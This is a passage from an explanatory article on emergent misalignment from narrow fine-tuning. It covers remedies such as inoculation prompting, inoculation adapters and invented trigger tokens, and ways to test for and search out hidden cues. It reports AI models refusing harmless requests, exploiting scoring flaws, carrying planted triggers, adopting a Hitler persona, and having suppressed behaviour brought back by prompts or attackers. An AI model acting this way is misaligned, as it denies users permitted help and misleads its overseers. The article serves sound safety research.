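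They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. As a remedy, they added 1,080 examples to some versions, either all general or half general and half copies with added openings. They then asked broad questions, with and without a sentence describing a situation from the subject of the bad advice. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

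| Added data | Situation sentence in the question | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 36.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| None | Yes | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General examples | No | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| General examples | Yes | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with added openings | No | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Half with added openings | Yes | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Adding only general examples reproduced the earlier finding in another model, with ordinary sentences as cues instead of code. The figures for models without added data are less reliable for questions with a situation sentence, because about 40% of those answers were incoherent and were excluded. Mai and Kaczér also tested mixtures in which bad advice made up only 10% of the original data. In those tests, misalignment on questions with a situation sentence fell to between 2.0% and 4.1% with the copies that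 had added openings, compared with 7.5% to 18.3% with general examples.

Duplicating the ordinary examples unchanged made almost no difference. Adding openings from everyday conversations, unrelated to the bad advice, provided about three quarters of the benefit. The model had apparently learned to respond partly to whether a user described a situation at all. General-purpose data made up of bare requests would not correct this.

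The method leaves the original bad advice in place. The model still gave bad answers about 99% of the time when asked for medical advice, and more than 90% of the time for law and security. Mai and Kaczér count this as a success because they wanted to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without interfering with whatever a customer was training the model to do. A developer who wants good medical advice still has to correct the medical data.

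The experiments used one small model and one ratio of added data. The method also depends on what it can copy. It found no usable openings in a set of contract clauses, and it wouldn't protect against a system prompt or output format missing from the training prompts.

### Whether the remedies are still worth using

The researchers who found these failures don't advise against dilution or later training. They argue that both remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduce it on prompts that contain the cue. Their figures for GPT-4o support this. Trained on insecure code alone, it gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions that evoked coding. If a share q of prompts contains the cue, the overall rate is

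R = q · c + (1 − q) · u,

where c is the rate with the cue and u is the rate without it. The table compares that model with one trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, taking u as 0.4% for the mixture.

| Share of prompts with the cue | Insecure code only | 20% mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 60.5% | 20.1% |

Dilution lowers the total in both cases. The benefit depends heavily on where the model will be used, because the cue would come up constantly in a coding assistant but rarely in a general chatbot. These totals are not estimates for real users, since the questions were chosen to bring out misalignment.

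The danger is that the diluted model would pass a test of ordinary questions, and the developer might then release it as a coding assistant. A model that gives misaligned answers to 20% of those questions would probably never reach users. Dilution is safest when the developer has already removed the bad examples they can find, and includes good replies to prompts like those in the bad examples that remain.

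It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The researchers call their set-up a toy setting, with small fine-tuning runs and no reinforcement learning. Every example in the bad portion was bad, and an obvious feature such as fish or code distinguished that portion from the rest. Mistakes scattered across an otherwise good data set would give a model much less to associate with the behaviour. But Murray and colleagues' work on Tülu 3 shows that real post-training mixtures can contain such distinguishing features. If one supplier's data were consistently poor, its house style could serve as the cue.

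## Adding a training prompt that accounts for the unwanted behaviour

Dilution and later training change the training data other than the bad examples. Inoculation prompting instead keeps the bad replies and changes their prompts to request or permit the unwanted trait, during training only. The resulting model usually shows the trait much less than a model trained on the same replies with the original prompts.

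### How the method works

Suppose the formal legal answers are also full of hedges, and rewriting thousands of them would cost too much. The developer could:

1. write a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You hedge every answer";
2. add it to the training examples that show the trait, without changing the replies;
3. fine-tune the model as usual;
4. leave the prompt out when the model goes into use.

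The original model already hedges when told to, so it has little left to learn about hedging from the examples, but it can still learn formality. In Ren and Sutherland's equation, the effect on other prompts depends on G, the gap between the model's prediction and the example. If the model gives a hedged opening a probability of 0.05 without a request to hedge and 0.90 with one (invented numbers), the gap for that opening falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

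Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish in general conversation but still often wrote in capitals. Training with a prompt for capitals instead produced a model that spoke Spanish in ordinary lower case.

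Inoculating against Spanish also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capital letters, though not Qwen2.5-7B's, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

The method also works when the model learns the two behaviours from different examples. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples included a request for Spanish, it reliably replied in French.

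### Preventing broad misalignment

Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on replies that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each data set made the model broadly misaligned, even the harmless one about taste. In all three cases, the same training prompt, telling the model it was a malicious assistant, greatly reduced the misalignment.

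Without the prompt, the inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour, so a model trained on insecure code kept writing it. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described malice in general and not insecure code. A developer who wants secure code would have to inoculate against insecure code specifically or correct the data.

The prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked about as well as the one about malice, but a very similar prompt that left out the errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. Small differences in wording also mattered. Prompts mentioning "malice" worked better than prompts that only mentioned being "evil".

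In another test, the model learned to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a planted trigger. The general prompt about malice did little to prevent the resulting misalignment. A prompt saying that the model was malicious only when it saw an unusual token prevented it, even without naming the token. A developer who suspects poisoned data may therefore be able to inoculate against it without finding the trigger.

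### How strongly the prompt brings out the trait

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduced the same method at about the same time, in a 2025 paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Their training sets included code that passed only the test shown in the prompt, and replies that confirmed whatever answer a user proposed. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), they found that inoculation works best when the prompt strongly brings out the unwanted trait in the model before training. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts without training on them, by sampling the original model's replies under each one.

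Inoculation prompting becomes unreliable if no prompt brings out the trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. One model could not yet write in the cipher it was being trained to use, another refused to produce hate speech when asked, and a third, a base model, followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest of the methods they compared on these tasks.

A prompt that inoculates well may also strongly trigger the unwanted behaviour after training. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment in which Joseph Bejjani trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also brought out the most misalignment when he used them again after training, and the two effects were almost perfectly correlated.

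Anthropic nevertheless uses the method. Its researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production reinforcement learning setting where models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring. Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that the company has since used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

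### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some system prompts could make an inoculated model misbehave again. One of these prompts only described the kind of code the model writes. Their paper gives it as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. *Conditional misalignment* examines the problem more thoroughly and finds triggers that are harder to foresee.

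The original insecure-code study included an "educational" control, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Tan and colleagues regard this as a form of inoculation, since the request accounts for the flaws. Later researchers trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this control's data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they put the questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average, with much higher rates for some questions, even though their wording said that the answer would not intentionally contain errors.

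Models trained on secure code stayed aligned in both settings, so the classroom wording was not harmful in itself. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. Users in the training data worded their requests and reasons in many ways, so varying an inoculation prompt's wording does not reliably prevent it from leaving a trigger.

The researchers also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about malice. These models gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts, including instructions to be truthful, while the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. Across all the system prompts tested, the inoculated models' misalignment rate peaked at 31%.

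The most extreme results came from a data set that mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions in an unusual format, whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. When tested without that prompt, four of the models never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of replies. Inoculation failed altogether in one model, which the researchers left out of further tests.

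With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation. Some prompts that only mentioned role-play also raised it, as did an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. A prompt's effect varied greatly between training runs. One prompt produced the name in none of one model's replies and 90% of another's. When the researchers inoculated with a different prompt, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts worded very similarly to that one. They present the two outcomes as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

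### Predicting which prompts act as triggers

An instruction with the opposite meaning often shares most of its words with the original, but similar wording only partly predicts which prompts trigger the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compares wording with similarity of internal activations as predictors in two sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers inoculated models against misalignment from five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

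They tried many other system prompts and scored each prompt t by

a(t) = average over q of cos( h(q, t), μ ).

Here h(q, t) is the model's internal activation just before it answers question q under system prompt t, and μ is the average activation over the inoculated training examples. A high score means the prompt puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training. The researchers compared this score with the similarity of the two prompts' texts, measured by a separate embedding model. They repeated the test on models that had learned to write in a foreign language and in capitals, and had been inoculated against the capitals. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the suppressed behaviour they brought back, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

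| Suppressed behaviour | Model | Internal similarity | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity was somewhat useful for misalignment but not for capitals. The internal measure resembles the distance that Li and colleagues used to predict where emergent misalignment appears, and its success suggests that inoculated behaviour spreads in a similar way. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the internal state directly to see whether the behaviour followed. The results also cover only one family of models.

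A developer could use the score to choose which of several hundred plausible system prompts to test first, but a low score would not show that a prompt is safe.

### Who writes the training replies

The insecure code came from another source, so GPT-4.1 might never have written those particular replies even when told to be malicious. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies under the inoculation prompt. *Conditional misalignment* tests whether this difference matters, using a data set of obviously wrong answers to trivia questions.

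The researchers used the training prompt to instruct GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They discarded every reply containing a word that began with "a", because a model trained on an unfiltered sample of its own output would have almost nothing to learn. They then trained GPT-4.1 either on 6,000 of its own replies or on Qwen's replies to the same questions.

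The training prompt explicitly confined the lies to trivia, but GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers to general questions when that exact prompt was restored. It did so on 11.6% of questions after on-policy training, which used its own replies, and on 21.6% after off-policy training, which used Qwen's. On-policy training also eliminated misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt and under one with the opposite meaning.

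In a further test with a longer prompt, on-policy training substantially reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. The researchers also created five data sets whose replies ranged from likely to unlikely under the model being trained. Training on less likely replies led to more misalignment when the trigger was present. This fits the idea that the remaining gap between the model's predictions and the training examples causes the remaining harm.

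Including written reasoning in the training data also seems to reduce misalignment. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason before each wrong answer, then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on either the reasoning and the answer or the answer alone. When tested with the exact training prompt, the model was misaligned 3.1% of the time with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The researchers also compare the 3.1% with an earlier result of 18.4%, but that model was trained on a different set of replies, so a halving is the fairer estimate. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-32B. A reasoning trace such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" may work like a longer inoculation prompt, by giving a harmless reason for the reply.

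These differences may explain why the method works so well in Anthropic's tests, where training was on-policy and included reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote finished transcripts to include an inoculation prompt and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acted as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* also suggests that exploiting a scoring flaw may be less closely associated with evil than the paper's own training data. The paper did not test full reinforcement learning, so it does not show how many triggers remain in production models.

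### Inoculating only part of the data

If every training example includes the inoculation prompt, none shows the model how to behave without it. The wanted trait can then also become tied to the prompt. In one case from Wichers and colleagues' paper, inoculating against playfulness also stopped a model from learning empathy. *Don't Inoculate Everything* addresses both problems with stratified inoculation, which uses a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

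The researchers gave the inoculation prompt only to the mixed examples and paired the clean ones with other prompts, including neutral instructions, irrelevant statements and instructions not to show the unwanted trait. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the examples seen in training. This reduced leakage more than ordinary inoculation in all six set-ups, which had wanted traits such as speaking French or using technical terms. It also preserved more of the wanted trait on average.

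Repeating clean examples would help by itself, so the researchers also ran a control that repeated them but kept the inoculation prompt on every example. Stratified inoculation still did better on both measures. With repetition, 5% clean data gave about as little leakage as 25% or 50% without it.

For the hedging lawyer, the clean examples would be formal answers without hedges. They need to be formal because, in the set-up that taught French and capital letters, clean examples in ordinary English left the model speaking hardly any more French than before training. The developer should also be strict about what counts as clean, because mislabelling a hedged answer as clean increases leakage, while adding the inoculation prompt to a clean answer does little harm. These findings come from labelling errors that the researchers introduced at random, but a real classifier might consistently miss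 the subtlest hedges.

The unwanted trait still appears when someone asks for it. To reduce this effect, the researchers replaced some of the bad replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait weakened roughly in proportion under that prompt, so replacing half the bad replies left about half of it. In another version, the inoculation prompt brought out the trait fully only with a password, which a developer could strip from users' messages. Neither version removed the trait, and the researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that might bring it out.

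### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

An inoculation adapter brings out the unwanted trait by changing the network, so it needs no prompt. Riché and colleagues first use LoRA to train an adapter, a set of added parameters, on data that show only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the original model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

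This worked in all three cases where prompts could not bring out the trait. In the cipher test, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word in training. The data for the first adapter don't have to match the task, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations suppressed the trait about as well as those trained on the task's own questions.

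The plain adapter also left fewer unexpected triggers. In three set-ups where negated or superficially similar prompts could trigger the behaviour after inoculation prompting, the researchers found no new triggers with the adapter. An automated auditor that held ten-turn conversations with the models also found none, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

Its main drawback is that it retains less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting does. In two further versions, training could reduce the adapter's strength for some inputs. These versions retained more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. Some triggers also returned, most visibly in the version that retained the most of the wanted trait. The confidence intervals across the nine set-ups are wide, so the size of any overall advantage over prompting is uncertain.

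### Using an invented word

Anyone can type an English training prompt, or something close to it, into a finished model. Two other refinements replace the English prompt with a new token that ordinary text cannot produce. A new token means nothing to the model at first, so the developer has to teach the model what the token means before using it to inoculate.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode and well everywhere else. A new token marked the quarantine mode. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, taught the model to hold conversations, and then fine-tuned it on risky advice under system prompts containing the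 token.

Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no special documents. Its average rate on broader tests of misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. Harmless features of the data, such as answering in German, still carried over. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and did about equally well on the broader tests.

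The token did not keep the behaviour out of users' reach. O'Brien and colleagues tried system prompts that put the assistant in a mode with an ordinary English name:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

The same prompts produced almost no misalignment before the fine-tuning on risky advice. The documents had explained the token in ordinary words, and those words also became cues.

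When reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice, the method was more consistent than inoculation prompting, and every run with the broadest set of documents had a rate of misbehaviour close to zero without the token. When the training also rewarded following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better, because the mid-trained models misbehaved more on test questions that came with similar instructions.

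The right settings were hard to find. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model learned more from the descriptions of bad behaviour than from the statements that limited this behaviour to one mode. The same procedure did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion.

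Africa and Holmes instead teach the token its meaning by freezing the model and training only the numbers that represent the token. They use about a thousand pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same request but only one shows the unwanted trait. The model has to use the token to name, recognise and compare the trait. They then fine-tune the model on the mixed data with the token as the entire system prompt, add clean examples as in stratified inoculation, and remove the token before release.

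The experiments tested three open models of roughly 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice and unpopular tastes. After stratified inoculation, the English training prompt made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the cases where a comparison was meaningful. With the invented-word method, the same prompt made at most 8% misaligned. For advice about extreme sports, Qwen's rate was 32% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the invented word. Leakage without any such prompt was similar for the two methods.

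The token had to be trained. When Africa and Holmes instead used an untrained copy of the word "thing" as the new token, typing "thing" brought the trait back in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did.

The method failed on two narrower traits. Qwen trained with it agreed with users' wrong answers 27% of the time without any label, compared with 18% after stratified inoculation and 30% with no inoculation. When asked to be abusive, models trained on abusive replies with this method were also more abusive than those trained with stratified inoculation. In OLMo, the method weakened the wanted trait, a habit of adding historical background, which appeared in 15% to 49% of answers instead of about 50%. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could also find prompts that restored much of the suppressed behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, though not in Qwen.

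### Explanation or trigger

There are two readings of why inoculation works. Tan and colleagues think that the prompt explains the unwanted behaviour away, so the model has less need to change in general. The other reading is that the model learns the behaviour in full and ties it to the prompt, which then works like any other trigger. Ren and Sutherland's equation has room for both. With an inoculation prompt p added to the training prompt x, the effect on another prompt x′ becomes roughly

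Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ − η · A(x′) · K(x′, p + x) · G(p + x, y).

A training prompt that accounts for the reply y makes G smaller, so the model has less to learn. Adding any fixed text to the training prompts can also make K smaller for prompts without that text, so what the model does learn affects those prompts less.

Tan and colleagues' experiments with wording show that a relevant prompt usually works better than an irrelevant one, which suggests that the second effect doesn't fully explain the result. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, although a matching experiment with a character who writes in capitals worked less well. Riché and colleagues' control adapters support the same conclusion, since an adapter with random parameters had no effect and one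 trained on an unrelated trait was much less effective than one trained on the relevant trait.

But irrelevant text has some effect, as the experiments with facts about Venus and perfume designers suggested. O'Brien and colleagues found the same with documents that attached only harmless behaviour to the token, such as relating every question to baking, or said that the token changed nothing. These documents still lowered misalignment by about 9 percentage points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with about 31 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. On the broader tests, much of the benefit may therefore have come from tying behaviour to a context, whatever the documents said about it.

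The explanation also can't account for what the model has stored. If the prompt had fully accounted for the bad replies, training would have barely changed how the model behaved under that prompt or under harmless ones. Yet instructions to be truthful made inoculated models misbehave, though they had no such effect on the original model. When Africa and Holmes put the invented word back into a released model's prompt, the unwanted trait returned, and they conclude that their method hides the trait without deleting it.

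Each reading therefore fits part of the evidence. A relevant prompt reduces how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learns, and on-policy replies and written reasoning reduce it further. What the model still learns tends to stay tied to the training context. That may be good enough for a harmless trait such as hedging, which users can still ask for. If the behaviour is dangerous, the developer has to treat the inoculation prompt, and anything that puts the model in a similar internal state, as a likely trigger.

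## Testing when the behaviour appears and repairing it

After training a model, the developer has to find out which of the likely triggers produce the behaviour. These include the intended cue, any accidental cues found in the data, the features of any bad examples, and inoculation prompts with their close variants. The developer also needs a way to search for cues that nobody thought of.

### Building the tests

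The basic test is a pair of prompts that differ only in one cue. The developer samples replies to both and calculates

effect of the cue = P(behaviour | prompt with the cue) − P(behaviour | same prompt without it).

Suppose the developer of the formal legal assistant suspects that long prompts trigger formality. One test would be to ask the model a short cooking question with and without irrelevant background. If 38% of the answers are formal without the background and 71% with it, the added length raises the rate by 33 percentage points. Comparing users' long and short questions would be less informative, because those also differ in other ways.

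Each pair also needs a request that gives the behaviour a chance to appear. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report that OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, complied with harmful requests about 7% of the time when they ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but rarely without one. They measured this with 100 replies to each of 120 requests. Neither harmful requests alone nor harmless questions with the same instructions would have revealed the problem.

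The developer should then reword each pair, because small changes can make a failure disappear. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 of their samples. It also always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". They could see no pattern in the wording. Their count also includes "Is 2+5≠7?", to which "no" is the right answer, so counting "no" replies can misclassify correct answers as failures.

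Some tests should copy their format from the training data, because a code-like template exposed the misalignment that remained after dilution. Others should use a format absent from the training data, to show whether the wanted behaviour carries over. For example, the benchmark released by Domingues and colleagues has five layouts of multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and a sixth for evaluation only.

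Developers need to test a fine-tuned model on the subject of its training examples, even when the replies in those examples are good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples made models behave worse, mainly on the subject of those examples. Llama 3.2 3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. Results on broad alignment tests did not change considerably.

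System prompts can also affect how often a behaviour appears. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts to their tests of Claude models, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. A developer should test with the system prompt that users will get, and also without a system prompt if some users will use the model that way.

Training several copies of the model on the same data with different random seeds shows how much a result depends on chance. The seed determines details such as the order of the examples. *Conditional misalignment* showed with inoculated models that a prompt can trigger a behaviour in one copy and have no effect on another. Suppose a cue triggers the behaviour in 30% of copies. The chance that none of three copies will respond to the cue is 0.7³, or 34%, and with ten copies it falls to 3%.

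If a language model judges the replies, the developer should check a sample of its judgements by hand. Domingues and colleagues compared two judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For flattery, kappa was 0.61 for one judge and 0.68 for the other. Each behaviour had only 14 to 32 labelled items, so the 95% confidence interval for the lower score was wide, from 0.37 to 0.86. A small difference between two models could easily come from the judge's errors.

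### How many replies to sample

After further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the code-like format. If each reply has an independent probability p of showing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it in none of n replies is

P(no sightings) = (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.0041 and n = 100, this is 0.9959^100, or about 66%. A developer who sampled 100 replies would therefore miss the behaviour about two times in three. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs

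n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0041) ≈ 730.

| True rate | Chance that 100 replies miss it | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.41% | 66% | 730 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if n replies contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The limit is 3% for 100 replies and about 14% for Murray and colleagues' 20 samples per wording.

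Seeing the behaviour once when the cue is present doesn't prove that the cue caused it. Misaligned replies were about ten times as common with the code-like format (0.41%) as with the ordinary questions (0.04%). To have an 80% chance of distinguishing these rates at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need roughly 2,600 replies in each condition. Whether such a large test is worthwhile depends on how much harm the behaviour could do. At a rate of 0.41%, a million prompts with the cue would produce about 4,100 misaligned replies.

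More samples also can't make up for too few questions. All the misaligned answers under the code-like format came from two of the eight questions, so the rate on those two averaged 1.64%. A developer who had picked four of the eight at random would have had a 21% chance of leaving out both, and would then have missed the problem however many replies they sampled. With a fixed budget, asking more questions is usually better than sampling each one more often. The developer should still report a rate for each question, because an average of 0.41% could include a question with a much higher rate.

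### Searching for unknown cues

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) is Murray and colleagues' tool for finding prompts that produce a particular kind of failure. It needs only the model's replies, so, unlike TURF, it works on commercial models.

The developer starts by writing a rubric that describes the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. The search also needs a stock of short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian", which Murray and colleagues took from Tülu 3's training prompts. It then repeats four steps:

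1. Choose up to five descriptions at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Each round produces about 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have a judge score each reply from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far.
4. Give more weight to the descriptions behind those prompts, so that the next round uses them more often.

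The weight of a description a is

w(a) = Σ_j s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j],

where s_j is the score of kept prompt j, A_j is the set of descriptions used to write it, and the bracketed term is 1 if a belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the search has kept three prompts. One scored 90 and came from "formal" and "mentions invoices", one scored 80 and came from "formal" and "asks for code", and one scored 30 and came from "in Russian". "Formal" then has a weight of 170 out of a total of 370, so the next round draws it 46% of the time, compared with 8% for "in Russian". At the start, each had the same chance.

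The scores usually stop improving after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search tends to settle on a different group of descriptions, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel. In February 2026 they published results for six commercial models and Tülu 3. For each model and type of failure, the table gives the percentage of the search's 75 prompts that produced the failure.

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
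|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradicting a correct user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

SURF searched for prompts that make the models fail, so these figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means SURF filled its whole list with failures, however rare such prompts are among real users' requests. Low figures are ambiguous too. Murray and colleagues say the results for maths may mean either that models rarely use maths in the wrong place or that the search worked badly. The companies have since released newer models, so the table is more useful as evidence that such failures were widespread than as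 a guide to choosing a model.

One of the prompts asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a PHP function called purchaseVoucher, modelled on an existing function that listed invoices. The model refused and warned of unauthorised access to financial data. In another prompt, a user described locking his son in a room while a friend cried, and Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle about a donkey.

To check whether such failures depended on exact wording, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variants of each prompt and sampled 100 replies to every variant. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Particular rewordings can still eliminate a failure, as happened with the sums.

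A developer with private training data should add descriptions taken from those data, since the search could miss a cue that isn't in Tülu 3's prompts. SURF also needs someone to describe the failure in advance. Xiao and Aranguri's method doesn't, but it requires the training data and access to the model's internal activations.

Researchers compared how OLMo 2's replies to users' prompts changed during preference training with the direction in which each training pair pushed the model. They then grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. In these groups, they found bold titles, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. A person still had to read the groups and decide which changes mattered.

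### Training the model to report its behaviour

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński published Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), a method that gets a fine-tuned model to produce a plain-language description of its own hidden behaviour. SAR uses a small adapter, trained separately for each model, and needs the data used to fine-tune that model.

They run up to 500 of the training prompts through the fine-tuned model, along with an equal number of general ones, and record the activations just before each reply begins. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter on 37 general prompts, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", none of which mentions the behaviour. The loss is

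L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S.

L_CE keeps the model's answers in the form of a self-report, and L_A pushes its activations towards the behaviour's direction while it answers. Without L_S, a model that has learned to reply in French might answer in French instead of mentioning the habit. The two λ terms are weights.

The researchers tested the method on seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour, and an eighth with none. The behaviours included the switch to French after a marker, false answers to trivia questions and poison in fish recipes. The researchers asked each model 100 general questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a hit if any of the five described the behaviour.

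| Average over the eight models | SAR | *Introspection Adapters* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a hit | 66% | 39% |
| Answers that claimed a wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |

*Introspection Adapters* trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones. Its hit rate was perfect on two of the behaviours and close to zero on two others, whereas SAR's stayed above 10% on all of them. Labels from six independent raters suggest that the earlier method produces 1.3 to 1.7 times as many wrong claims as SAR, so the paper's phrase "roughly halves" somewhat overstates the reduction.

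The model's reports depend on what it has learned as well as on its training data. Early in the French training, when the marker had little effect on the model's replies, at most 8% of questions produced a hit. Once the marker reliably brought out French, more than half did. Some reports described side effects that the training data don't show directly. For example, one report from the model trained on poisonous recipes included the phrase "adding a dash of danger to my replies". However, the raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that an automatic judge had classed as this broad.

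SAR detects the behaviour but not its trigger. A model may correctly report that it switches to French but give a false condition, such as a user greeting it in Spanish. Wrong claims are also common enough that a developer should treat each report as a suggestion and use matched prompts to test whether the behaviour exists and when it appears. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested only behaviours learned through supervised fine-tuning, not those learned through rewards.

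### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit

Rewards played a central part in a case that OpenAI investigated in its own products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists one phrase that users reported: "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

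In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

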